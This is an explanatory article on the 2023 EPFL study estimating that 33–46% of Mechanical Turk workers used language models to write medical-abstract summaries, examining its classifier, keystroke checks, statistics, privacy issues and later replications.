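# EPFL's "Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence" Study of Crowd Workers Using Language Models

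## What the study asked, and of whom

In June 2023, three computer scientists at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, estimated that 33–46% of the crowd workers who wrote summaries for them on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a large language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) based the estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* on 46 short texts, which they sorted with their own text classifier and checked against a log of keystrokes.

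A crowd worker does small paid tasks through an online marketplace, such as labelling a photograph or filling in a survey. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text in reply to written instructions, and ChatGPT was the most widely used in mid-2023. Researchers depend on crowd workers, who labelled the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that computer scientists used to train many image-recognition systems, and who are the subjects in many large psychology experiments.

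### The marketplace and the title

Mechanical Turk (MTurk) opened to the public in November 2005. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, it grew out of Amazon's effort to remove tens of thousands of duplicate product pages. The company's engineers tried to write software to do this, and gave up. A person could spot a duplicate easily, but there were far too many for a small team, so Amazon split the job into pieces and sent them to people over the internet. It later sold the same arrangement to other businesses.

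Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, both then at Amazon, explained the mechanics in 2006 in ACM Queue, a magazine for software developers. A "requester" posts tasks and sets a price for each, from one cent up. The requester can also require workers to meet "qualifications" before taking a task, such as passing a language test or having a minimum success rate on earlier tasks. Amazon releases the money only after the requester approves the worker's answer.

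Amazon Mechanical Turk is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. Barr and Cabrera wrote that a program sends off a task much as it would call any other piece of software, although people do the work. Amazon called this "artificial artificial intelligence". The EPFL paper's title adds a third "artificial" for the worker who passes the task to an LLM.

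Amazon closed MTurk on 30 September 2026, and its notice gave no reason beyond "Following an assessment, we've made the decision to close". Some press reports mentioned the study alongside the closure. The Next Web, in *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, ran the 46% figure under a heading about nearly half the workers using AI, and suggested that the study had measured a gap between people and machines that has since closed. Amazon has not connected the closure to the study. Krista Pawloski, who began working on the platform in 2008 and later organised its workers, described years of quiet divestment while rivals took the business, in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, her October 2026 essay for In These Times. The closure is not evidence for the study's estimate, because a business decision in 2026 doesn't show how 44 people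 wrote their summaries three years earlier.

### Why a worker's use of an LLM would matter

The authors begin with why researchers pay people for text. Some do so because they study people. Others need human reference data, often called gold-standard data, which is text or labels made by people and used to train or judge a model. That need had become pressing by 2023, because several groups had reported that LLMs label text better than crowd workers do, or that LLMs can stand in for survey respondents, and the natural way to check such claims is to collect answers from people.

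The next premise is that workers had an incentive to use an LLM. MTurk paid by the piece, so anyone who finished sooner earned more per hour, and an LLM speeds up the work. The requester could also refuse a submission, so workers had a reason to hand in something fluent and complete, which an LLM helps them write.

If workers act on that incentive without saying so, the buyer pays human prices for model output. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that the buyer could have prompted the LLM directly, probably for less. The problem is worse for a researcher who wants human summaries as a benchmark for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT wrote those summaries, the comparison mostly measures how closely ChatGPT's outputs match each other.

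The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but they don't hold equally well everywhere. Workers may not act on an incentive, so the authors set out to measure whether they do. The premise about what buyers want fits a psychologist much better than a retailer who needs product photos sorted and doesn't care how. That retailer loses, at most, the difference in price between a worker and a model. The group later narrowed its claim along these lines. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, which reports experiments on the research marketplace Prolific, they advise researchers to ask whether they want data representative of human behaviour, preferences and opinions, and if so, whether the diversity of the answers matters. They expect the most damage where both answers are yes.

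All of this assumes that "human data" has a clear meaning. It has one only relative to a purpose. Take a researcher who wants to know which facts people keep when they shorten a medical abstract, which is roughly what the experiment behind the EPFL study was about. The authors' own hard case is the spellchecker: is text written with its help synthetic? For this researcher, surely not. The spellchecker repairs "mortalty" and leaves the choice of facts alone. (A linguist who studies spelling mistakes would have to throw the same text away.)

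Translation is a harder case. A worker might read the abstract, write her summary in Portuguese and have ChatGPT translate it into English. She chose the facts, but ChatGPT wrote the English sentences, so researchers can still use the text to study what people remember, though not how they phrase things. Another worker might ask ChatGPT for a summary and change a few words by hand. She has read the whole text and typed part of it, but the model chose the facts, and the researcher was paying for a person to make that choice.

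So the answer depends on which part of the work the model did and whether the researcher was studying that part. The finished text may not show either. "Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence" says that workers produced summaries "with the help of LLMs", which covers both a draft accepted whole and a paragraph that ChatGPT only polished.

The study's question also shouldn't be read as an accusation. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns against conflating LLM use with cheating, and adds that the help might be welcome in some studies. The same caution applies to the MTurk workers in this study. The task instructions didn't mention language models, so a worker who used ChatGPT broke no rule stated in them, though doing so could still spoil the data for the researcher's purpose.

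### The task

The EPFL researchers reused a task from *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), an experiment modelled on the children's game of telephone. One worker shortened the abstract of a medical paper from about 2,000 characters to about 1,000. Another worker, who saw only that summary, cut it to 500, and so on through 250 and 125 characters down to 64. Each abstract had eight chains. (The 2023 paper describes eight increasingly short summaries of each abstract, which confuses the number of chains with the five target lengths.) For comparison, other workers shortened the original abstract directly to each length. Any extra damage in the chains therefore came from passing the message along, which the 2019 paper calls the "telephone effect", and not from brevity alone.

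A good deal of extra damage occurred, and it affected the papers' conclusions most. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but that the association reversed once the researchers adjusted for smoking and other factors. The final summary in one chain contradicted the original finding.

The data in this experiment were the workers' own errors, so if the workers had used an LLM, the experiment would have measured how a model loses information rather than how people do. In 2019 Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting, and told workers they had done so.

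Veselovsky and colleagues kept the 16 abstracts, all from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with four each on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. They dropped the chain and asked for a single summary. Workers were told to read a text of around 400 words carefully and summarize the most important information in at least 100 words, as if informing another person. The researchers added that they expected high quality and would check some summaries by hand. This time workers could paste text. A script logged keystrokes in the text box and every copy and paste on the page, whether by keyboard shortcut or mouse, but nothing outside that page.

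A worker could paste these instructions into ChatGPT unchanged, with the abstract underneath, because they address the reader directly, state the task and give a length. The researchers did much the same to generate synthetic summaries for training their classifier, using the task instruction as their prompt.

The researchers say they chose this task partly because summarising a medical abstract is laborious for a person and easy for an LLM. That makes it a sensible way to test whether crowd workers use LLMs at all, but a poor basis for estimating average use across text tasks, since few would tempt workers more to use one.

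Workers earned 1 dollar per summary. The authors estimated that each summary would take about four minutes, which they considered conservative and which comes to 15 dollars an hour. That is generous for MTurk, where the median worker earned about 2 dollars an hour according to a 2017 estimate cited by IEEE Spectrum. But four minutes looks tight for somebody working unaided. In a rough calculation that is not the authors', reading the abstract at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes a minute and forty seconds. That leaves two minutes and twenty seconds to write 100 words, or about 43 words a minute of steady typing, with no pauses to work out terms such as "hazard ratio". Because the pay was per summary, workers still had an incentive to hurry. A worker who needed eight minutes earned 7.50 dollars an hour, while one who pasted in an LLM's answer within a minute earned at a rate of 60 dollars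 an hour.

### The workers

Around 1 June 2023, the authors collected 48 summaries from 44 workers, an average of three per abstract. For two of the abstracts, they found a pair of duplicate summaries and kept one from each pair, which left 46. They do not explain how the duplicates arose. Since almost every worker wrote just one summary, the authors treat the share of summaries and the share of workers as the same.

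Veselovsky and colleagues do not report the 44 workers' ages, countries or experience on the platform. They also do not mention a qualification filter, which matters more because requesters on MTurk often used one, and the choice affects who takes part. Some requesters required a high approval rate on past tasks. Others admitted only holders of Amazon's "Masters" qualification. According to *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), this excluded everyone who had joined after 2019, because Amazon had stopped granting it. A sample of Masters would have consisted of experienced workers with a reputation to protect. A task open to everyone would have drawn a different group, perhaps more willing to cut corners, perhaps just newer. The public description of the code repository containing the study's task page and data lists no filter either, so it is unknown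 whether one applied and which part of the MTurk workforce the 44 resemble.

Veselovsky and colleagues posted the paper on 13 June 2023, less than two weeks after the workers had written their summaries. It was a preprint, a manuscript that researchers put online without waiting for a journal. In a note in the text, they called it work in progress, said they were still running the task, and promised to update the preprint. They seem not to have done so. In September 2025 the preprint server still showed only the original version, and the group cited the MTurk study as a preprint when it published its Prolific experiments. The published estimate for MTurk therefore still comes from the first 46 summaries.

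## The text classifier and the 33–46% figure

To estimate how many of the 46 summaries came from an LLM, Veselovsky and colleagues had to judge each one by its wording. They tested an existing detector, GPTZero, on ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, and it identified six. They also noted that OpenAI's detector identified only 26% of LLM-written text. So they trained their own classifier, which they also expected to be cheaper and faster than a paid service on larger datasets.

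### Ready-made detectors in 2023 and since

Detectors did even worse in another test from the same month. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) took ten answers that people had written for an earlier online study and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. They ran both sets through seven detectors, including GPTZero. The detectors flagged ChatGPT's answers in 7 of 70 readings and the human answers in 7 of 65, so a flag was no help in identifying who had written a text. The researchers called such systems "completely unusable". However, their texts averaged under 60 words, and short texts are harder to classify. The EPFL summaries were supposed to be at least 100 words long.

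Human readers did better, but not well enough to replace a classifier. Lebrun and colleagues showed 42 students the human answers alongside ChatGPT answers reworked by a paraphrasing tool, and the students mistook 21% of the human answers for machine-written ones. Many researchers still judge by reading the answers themselves. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who use crowd work, 44 respondents had noticed LLM-written answers, and they most often cited an AI-like writing style as the clue.

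Commercial detectors have improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, matched 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with passages by four newer LLMs. Their Amazon reviews averaged about 80 words, comparable in length to the EPFL summaries. GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of the human reviews and missed 0.5% to 5% of the synthetic ones, depending on the LLM. For Pangram, a newer commercial detector, both error rates were 0.5% or lower. These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold on the same passages they then scored.

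By late 2026 researchers no longer needed a specialised detector. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, simply asked general-purpose LLMs whether a person or an AI had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, as did Pangram 4.1. Among 9,687 human documents, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. (One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker.)

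None of this shows how well the EPFL classifier worked in June 2023. But the study's data are public, so anyone could easily check its results by running a current detector on the 46 summaries.

### Training the classifier

The researchers fine-tuned e5-base, a language model that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its content. Fine-tuning meant continuing the model's training on examples labelled "human" or "synthetic" to teach it to tell the two apart. They made five passes through the examples and kept the version that did best on a small set of texts held back for that purpose.

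The 144 human examples were the 16 original medical abstracts and 128 summaries that MTurk workers had written for the 2019 telephone-game experiment, before ChatGPT existed. To make the synthetic examples, the authors gave ChatGPT the task instructions. They suspected that many workers had done the same, because the copy-and-paste log showed that workers often copied the instructions. The authors generated ten summaries of each abstract at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1, for a total of 320 synthetic texts. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.

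The classifier processed at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of any text. That covers a whole 100-word summary but only the first part of an original abstract.

Veselovsky and colleagues tested the classifier in two ways. For the summary-level split, they shuffled all the texts, trained on 75%, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 15%. Accuracy was 99%, and sensitivity, the share of synthetic texts labelled correctly, was 98%. But summaries of the same abstract could land in both the training set and the test set, so the classifier could have partly memorised how ChatGPT describes a particular study, such as a trial of weight-loss diets.

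The abstract-level split addresses that suspicion, because the authors trained and validated the classifier on texts about 12 of the abstracts and tested it on texts about the other four. Accuracy was still 97%, so the classifier must have learned something about ChatGPT's summaries that doesn't depend on their subject. The authors call this a fingerprint, and they take the high scores as a sign that ChatGPT's summaries vary little.

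The researchers used the classifier from the summary-level split for the count because it was more accurate. This was also sensible because the 2023 workers summarised the same 16 abstracts, so all the abstracts were familiar to the classifier. But the workers were new, and neither split tests how well the classifier works on new writers, since every human summary in both came from the 2019 workers.

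### From scores to a percentage

For each summary the classifier returns a score called a logit, which converts to a probability by the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Counting the synthetic summaries requires a threshold for the classifier's logit scores. At a threshold of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%, the classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries synthetic, or 46%. The authors then raised the threshold to 4, a probability of about 98%, to avoid counting ambiguous texts, and 15 summaries remained, or 33%. The headline figure of 33–46% combines these two results.

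Six summaries make the difference between 33% and 46%. They may be the texts whose authorship is inherently hardest to decide, such as a ChatGPT draft that a worker revised, though the scores alone can't show this. Later detectors also have difficulty with intermediate cases. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT's release when only the label "AI" counts as a positive. When "mixed" counts too, Pangram's rate is much higher. GPTZero's rises about tenfold if the researchers also accept its less confident verdicts.

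The 98% figure is the classifier's own score, and neural networks' scores often overstate their accuracy. A reader could take the number literally only if the authors had calibrated the scores, adjusting them until texts scored at 98% were synthetic 98% of the time. They reported no calibration for the MTurk study but added it in their later Prolific experiments.

The 33–46% range shows how the count changes when the same classifier applies a stricter threshold to the same 46 texts. It doesn't include sampling error, for which the paper gives separate confidence intervals of 31% to 61% at the lower threshold and 20% to 45% at the higher one. Together, sampling error and the choice of threshold already allow for anything from about 20% to 61% of workers having used an LLM.

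*Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, called 46 summaries "a rather small sample", which seems fair. Quadrupling the sample would roughly halve the width of the intervals. The authors later ran the task again on Prolific with more than three times as many workers, and reported an interval of 26% to 40% in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. The larger sample made the estimate for Prolific more precise but did not narrow the interval for MTurk.

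All these intervals are also calculated as if the classifier's labels were correct, so they don't include any uncertainty from misclassified summaries.

### Does the test accuracy carry over to new workers?

A classifier trained to separate two sets of text will use any difference that separates them, and these sets differ in several ways besides authorship.

The most important difference is in the instructions. ChatGPT received the 2023 instructions, while the 2019 workers had shortened texts to a set number of characters. Some of the features that seem to identify ChatGPT's writing could therefore come from the instructions. People who follow the 2023 instructions will probably produce some of the same features, perhaps a similar length or way of introducing the study, and the classifier may treat those features as evidence that ChatGPT wrote their text.

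Veselovsky and colleagues describe the 128 human summaries as "high-quality" but don't explain how they chose them, so careless or average human writing may be missing from the training data. The summaries were also four years old and came from the workers on the platform at that time.

The test could not have revealed a problem of this kind, because its human texts came from the same 144. It was also small, with about 22 human texts (15% of 144), two or three of which would be original abstracts by medical researchers rather than summaries by workers. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 13% would label all 22 correctly about one time in twenty.

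How much would such errors matter? Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. The observed share of positives is a mixture of people correctly flagged and people wrongly flagged:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

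The table applies it to the 21 of 46 summaries flagged at the lower threshold. These calculations are illustrative and do not come from the EPFL paper. The error rates are assumptions, except those in the first row, which roughly match the reported test results.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 45% |
| 0.98 | 0.87 | 38% |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 43% |
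| 0.70 | 0.98 | 64% |

The estimate barely changes if the classifier was as accurate on the new workers' summaries as on its test set, but it drops from 46% to 33% if the classifier wrongly flagged one human summary in five. The match with the lower headline figure is a coincidence, because that figure comes from raising the classifier's threshold. The higher threshold removes doubtful cases, but a person whose summary closely resembles ChatGPT's for the reasons above could still score over 98%.

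For the whole 46% to be a mistake, the classifier would have had to flag nearly half of all human summaries. Detectors can fail that badly. Jabarian and Imas tested an older open-source detector, trained on the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it misjudged between 31% and 78% of human passages depending on the genre. But those passages and the LLMs in that test were very different from the detector's training data. The EPFL classifier was trained on summaries from the same task, with the same abstracts and workers from the same platform. Under those conditions, a false positive rate of 10% or 20% seems possible, but one near 50% would be surprising.

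### LLM text the classifier may have missed

The published figure would be too low if the classifier missed synthetic text. All of its synthetic training texts came from ChatGPT, using the same prompt, but a worker could have used GPT-4 or Claude instead, or asked ChatGPT for something plainer.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested how well detectors trained on one LLM version catch text from another. They had 23 versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, trained a detector for each version, and set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors caught almost every rewrite by the version they were trained on, but the one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, a much later model from the same company.

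Their results are more reassuring for a study done in 2023 than that number suggests. Detectors failed mainly on models from a different generation than the one they were trained on, and often worked on models from other companies. A detector trained on a late-2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, which Meta released at around the same time. A worker who preferred another LLM in June 2023 would have been using a model from the same period as ChatGPT, so the classifier had a reasonable chance of catching its text. This is an inference, because Nakajima and Mizuno tested nothing older than the GPT-4 of June 2023 and studied rewrites rather than summaries.

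Edited text is the bigger worry, because even in 2026 detectors have the most trouble with texts that combine human and machine work. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate LLM that Desai and colleagues tested, judged the prose correctly in 96% of fully AI-generated documents, but in only 81% of documents in which an LLM had written up or polished a person's ideas. AI text was also easy to disguise in 2023. After Lebrun and colleagues put ChatGPT's answers through the paraphrasing tool, none of their seven detectors flagged any of them.

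An MTurk worker who only wanted to finish had little reason to take that extra step. One who edited ChatGPT's sentences by hand, or used it to correct her English, may well have ended up below the threshold. If the classifier caught only 70% of the LLM-assisted summaries and rarely flagged the others, the true share at the lower threshold would be 64%, as in the last row of the table. The two kinds of error can also nearly cancel out. If the classifier correctly labelled 80% of the LLM-assisted summaries and 80% of the others, the estimate would be 43%, close to the original 46%, even though about nine of the 46 summaries would be mislabelled.

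### The dispute over detectors and the authors' answer

Critics of AI detection have mostly focused on detectors in general. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which reports experiments on LLM use by survey respondents, cites the harsh verdict of Lebrun and colleagues and a finding by Wu and colleagues that even leading detectors are unreliable in realistic settings. These criticisms are largely compatible with the EPFL researchers' argument that ready-made detectors failed on their task and that a classifier built for a single task may do better. Their test scores support this argument, but only within the limits of what they tested.

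They gave a more specific answer in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, where they retrained the classifier with GPT-4 summaries added and applied the correction described above to their own estimate. It rose slightly, from 33.3% to 35.4%. But they took the error rates from the training data, whose human summaries again dated from 2019. If summaries people wrote under the 2023 instructions look more like ChatGPT's, the correction underestimates how often the classifier mistakes human writing for ChatGPT's.

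The researchers' comparison with GPTZero is better evidence. GPTZero labelled 28.5% of the same Prolific summaries synthetic, against 33.3% for their own classifier, and the two detectors agreed on about 86% of summaries in the second Prolific experiment. The researchers had not trained GPTZero on the 2019 summaries, so it could not have confused the 2023 instructions with machine authorship in the way their own classifier might. If that confusion had produced a large share of the positives, GPTZero's total should have been much lower. The agreement would be stronger evidence with a better detector, since GPTZero had missed four of ten ChatGPT summaries in the researchers' earlier trial. They published no such comparison for the 46 summaries from MTurk.

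The authors could have measured the false positive rate directly without much difficulty. Lebrun and colleagues had their students work in a laboratory, on computers locked to the questionnaire. If people had summarised the 16 abstracts in such a room, under the 2023 instructions, the authors could have counted how many of these human-written texts the classifier flagged. Without that test, the only evidence about false positives among the MTurk workers themselves comes from the keystroke log.

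## What the keystroke record confirms

Both figures in the 33–46% estimate come from the classifier's labels alone, although the EPFL paper's abstract attributes the estimate to "a combination of keystroke detection and synthetic text classification". The classifier was given only the finished summaries. Veselovsky and colleagues then used the keystrokes to check whether the labels fitted the way workers had entered their text.

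Press coverage made this less clear. The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources* repeated the "combination" wording. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* went further and described copying and pasting as a sign that a submission was generated. By that rule, ChatGPT would have written 41 of the 46 summaries (89%). The researchers wrote that pasting alone doesn't imply ChatGPT use.

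Keeping the keystrokes out of the classifier's input was the right choice, because otherwise their agreement with its labels would have meant very little. The separation wasn't quite complete, since the keystroke log had influenced the authors' choice of prompt for their synthetic training texts. But the classifier had no data on which of the 46 summaries involved pasting.

### From pasting to authorship

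The script logged only activity on the task page, so it could record that a worker had pasted something but not a conversation with ChatGPT in another tab. The researchers needed two assumptions to infer from a paste whether a person or a model had written the text.

The researchers assumed that a person wrote any summary typed entirely in the box, so a "synthetic" label on one is a false positive. They also assumed that a pasted summary with very little of the original abstract in it is probably synthetic. A worker who pastes pieces of the abstract should leave long stretches of it in the summary. If there are none, the pasted text came from somewhere else, most likely an LLM, and a "human" label would be a false negative.

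The authors ran both checks at the stricter threshold, where the classifier labelled 15 summaries synthetic:

| Classifier's label | Some pasting | No pasting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Human | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Total | 41 | 5 | 46 |

The "some pasting" column includes everything from pasting the name of a drug to pasting the whole summary. It also contains most of the summaries labelled human.

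### How much five typed summaries can prove

All five summaries typed without pasting were labeled "human", which Veselovsky and colleagues took to suggest a low false positive rate. The result does point that way, but five texts are a very small sample, as two calculations that are not from the paper show.

The first asks how high the false positive rate could be if the classifier made no mistakes in five attempts. Medical researchers face this question when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper limit for zero events among n patients:

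upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the accepted risk of setting the limit too low, usually 5%. For five summaries:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

So the result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 45%. A rate of 33% would produce about 15 synthetic labels among the 46 summaries even if no worker had used ChatGPT. That is unlikely given the classifier's performance on its test texts, but five typed summaries are too few to rule it out. A classifier that wrongly flagged one human summary in five would still pass this check about a third of the time.

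Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm, and the same caution applies here. Their formula can also be used to calculate how large a sample a study needs. To rule out a false positive rate above 10%, the researchers would have needed 29 typed summaries with no errors. Since only about one summary in nine was free of pasting, they would have had to collect roughly 270 summaries.

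The second calculation asks how surprising the zero in the table is. Suppose the classifier's labels had nothing to do with pasting, as if somebody had dealt the 15 synthetic labels at random among the 46 summaries. The chance that all 15 would land on the 41 pasted ones is

C(41,15) / C(46,15) = 0.12

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. About one random deal in eight would produce the same zero. Researchers conventionally ask for less than one in twenty before they treat a pattern as more than chance. Because nearly everyone pasted, the synthetic labels had few places to land where they would have embarrassed the classifier.

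The published table checks the 33% figure against the keystroke record, but not the 46% figure, which comes from the lower threshold. At that threshold the classifier labelled 21 summaries synthetic, six more than at the higher one, and the authors do not report whether any of those six were typed. If none were, the check would be more convincing, because 21 random labels would all miss the typed summaries only about 4% of the time. If any were, those labels would be false positives under the authors' assumption.

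Even a larger sample of typed summaries might not represent all human-written ones. Workers who type straight into the box may produce rougher prose than those who draft carefully elsewhere and run a grammar checker. The classifier could do well on the rougher prose and still mistake the more polished writing for ChatGPT's. In the group's larger experiment on Prolific, the retrained classifier labelled 9% of summaries as synthetic when workers had not copied text, and 55% when they had.

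### Overlap with the abstract

For the 41 pasted summaries, the researchers measured how much of the original abstract remained. They took the longest unbroken run of characters that appears in both texts, called the longest common substring, and divided its length by the length of the abstract.

The abstract on weight-loss diets contains the words "attendance was strongly associated with weight loss". If a worker kept that phrase and reworded everything else, the common substring would be 51 characters long, an overlap of around 2.5% for an abstract of about 2,000 characters. If a worker pasted in the whole abstract and left it unchanged, the overlap would be 100%.

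Thirteen of the pasted summaries had an overlap below 10%, and the classifier labelled ten of these synthetic. It also labelled five of the other 28 synthetic. Veselovsky and colleagues concluded that workers had pasted LLM output, rather than parts of the abstract, into the summaries labelled synthetic.

Chance is a poor explanation for this result. If the labels were unrelated to overlap, ten or more of the 15 would fall among those 13 summaries in only about one in 2,000 random assignments (again, this calculation is not from the paper). On the numbers alone, this result is much stronger than the one for the typed summaries.

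But the classifier's training data could also explain this pattern, because the 16 original abstracts were among its examples of human writing. It may have learned to treat sentences from the abstracts as a sign of human writing, and so tend to label summaries that copy long passages from them as human. It could then produce much the same split even if it were poor at telling a worker's own words from ChatGPT's. So the overlap result isn't independent confirmation in the way that the typed summaries are.

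The measure is also crude. It counts only the single longest run, so a worker could combine four 25-word passages from different parts of the abstract and score about 8% without writing any of the summary. People who summarise in their own words will also have low overlap. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that, among summaries by Prolific workers who had copied text, 91% of those labelled synthetic shared less than a fifth of their text with the abstract, as did 71% of those labelled human.

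The classifier labelled the remaining three low-overlap summaries on MTurk as human. If the second assumption holds, they are LLM texts that the classifier missed. It would then have caught only ten of 13, or 77%, compared with 98% of the synthetic texts in its test, though some misses are expected at a threshold meant to leave doubtful cases unflagged. If the assumption fails, workers may have written the three summaries themselves somewhere else.

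### Innocent pasting and retyped answers

Workers can have many reasons to paste text that don't involve an LLM. The authors found that workers often pasted difficult phrases or entire abstracts into the text box and reused them. A worker might also cut a sentence from the end of her summary and paste it at the beginning.

Other workers may draft in a word processor, perhaps because they once lost an answer when a page reloaded. *A Penny for Your Prompts* considers this uncommon, since browsers have built-in spellcheckers, and suggests telling participants not to do it. It also mentions people who copy their own answer into a grammar checker. These cases matter more for the EPFL check than copying from the abstract does, because they produce pasted text that a person wrote but that overlaps little with the abstract.

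Translation and editing tools are harder to classify. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) uses the term "Partial LLM Mediation" for participants who use an LLM for part of a task, such as translation or wording. Under the study's broad definition, a synthetic label would be correct even for a summary that ChatGPT only translated. The paste event looks the same whether ChatGPT wrote the summary or only translated it into English.

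The assumption about typed text can also fail, because a worker can read ChatGPT's answer in one window and type it into another. *A Penny for Your Prompts* considers it unlikely that workers would do this, since retyping saves no time over answering the survey unaided. That is plausible for a short survey answer, but less so for a summary of a medical abstract, where most of the effort goes into understanding the text and deciding what to keep. When the EPFL group disabled copying and pasting for some of its Prolific workers, 4.9% of those who had not been asked to avoid LLMs still said they had used AI tools.

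MTurk workers were allowed to paste text, so they had little reason to retype an answer from ChatGPT. People therefore probably wrote most of the five typed summaries themselves. If even one came from an LLM, the classifier missed it, and only four human texts remain to test for false positives. The upper limit on the false positive rate then rises from 45% to 53%.

A more detailed log can help identify retyping. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the timing of key presses, because people pause and revise differently when they compose a text than when they copy one out. The models could often detect retyped and paraphrased LLM answers, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) between 64% and 96% on new writers and new texts. The EPFL researchers used their log only to separate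 summaries that involved pasting from those that didn't.

The EPFL researchers could have learned more from what workers copied. Someone who copies the task instructions, leaves the page and returns with 100 new words has probably given them to an LLM, though a worker with weak English might have put them through a translator. The researchers noticed that workers often copied the instructions, but they didn't publish a count or report whether these workers submitted the summaries that the classifier labelled synthetic. *A Penny for Your Prompts* flags participants who copy text from the survey and also paste in at least ten words from outside it, a rule that doesn't flag most people who only move their own writing around. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, the researchers compared flagged participants' keystrokes with their final answers by hand.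 Either method would have tested the classifier more directly than recording only whether workers pasted.

### The workers' privacy

Keystroke logs can include text the worker chose not to submit, such as deleted sentences and anything pasted by mistake. If the log includes timings, it may also identify the worker. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 keystrokes were enough to identify one user among 1,000, and typing a 100-word summary takes several hundred.

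Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that keystroke tracking could infringe on privacy if researchers handle it badly. They tracked only keystrokes in the summary box and copying and pasting on the page. They warned that more expansive tracking could be problematic, but didn't specify how much would be too much.

The EPFL study could have followed a stricter standard for what it recorded. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, which cites the study, advises researchers to record only metadata, such as whether a participant typed or pasted, and never sensitive information. Following this advice would still have allowed both published checks, because the table uses only a yes or no for each summary and the overlap measure uses the summary the worker submitted.

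The authors do not say whether they told workers about the keystroke logging. The task instructions don't mention keystrokes, but workers could have been notified elsewhere, such as in a consent form. The Decoder called the monitoring "unannounced", which may be accurate, but the word does not appear in the paper.

Later researchers have been more explicit about logging. Mehta and colleagues make consent to it a condition of using their system. The consent form for *A Penny for Your Prompts* told participants that the researchers would record what they typed, where they clicked and how they moved the mouse. This warning doesn't seem to have deterred those participants from using LLMs, since the researchers still flagged most of the ones from MTurk for suspected LLM use.

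## Whether the figure holds on other platforms, tasks and dates

Veselovsky and colleagues studied one task on one marketplace and acknowledged that their result may not hold for other tasks, particularly those that LLMs do badly. But they expected similar levels of LLM use in any text task whose instructions a worker can give an LLM as a prompt. That would include much paid online work, including most open-ended survey questions.

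Several later studies are relevant to this guess, but their results don't form a time series because they count different things as LLM use. Some use a classifier's labels, while others use what workers admit, patterns of copying and pasting, or signs that software filled in the whole survey.

### The same task on Prolific

The closest comparison is the EPFL group's own repeat of the task on Prolific on 3 July 2023, run with researchers from Microsoft and Prolific. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, gives three estimates of LLM use: 33.3% from a simple count at the 50% threshold, 35.4% after correcting for classifier error, and 35.2% from averaging the classifier's calibrated scores. All three depend on the same classifier, so their agreement provides limited reassurance.

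The 2023 preprint of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports 168 workers, while the published article reports 161 and the same percentages. One of these, 33.3%, matches 56 out of 168 but no whole number out of 161, so the article's percentages probably come from the preprint. A difference of seven workers would hardly change them.

The MTurk figure comparable to 33.3% is 46%, because both use the 50% threshold. The MTurk sample was small, so the gap could be due to chance. If workers on the two platforms used LLMs equally often, samples of these sizes would still differ by this much about one time in eight (a calculation that appears in neither paper).

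The platforms differed more clearly in the share of workers who copied and pasted, which was 53% on Prolific and 89% on MTurk. The classifier labelled 55% of these workers' summaries synthetic on Prolific and at most 51% (21 of 41) on MTurk. The overall figure for Prolific may be lower simply because fewer workers there pasted anything.

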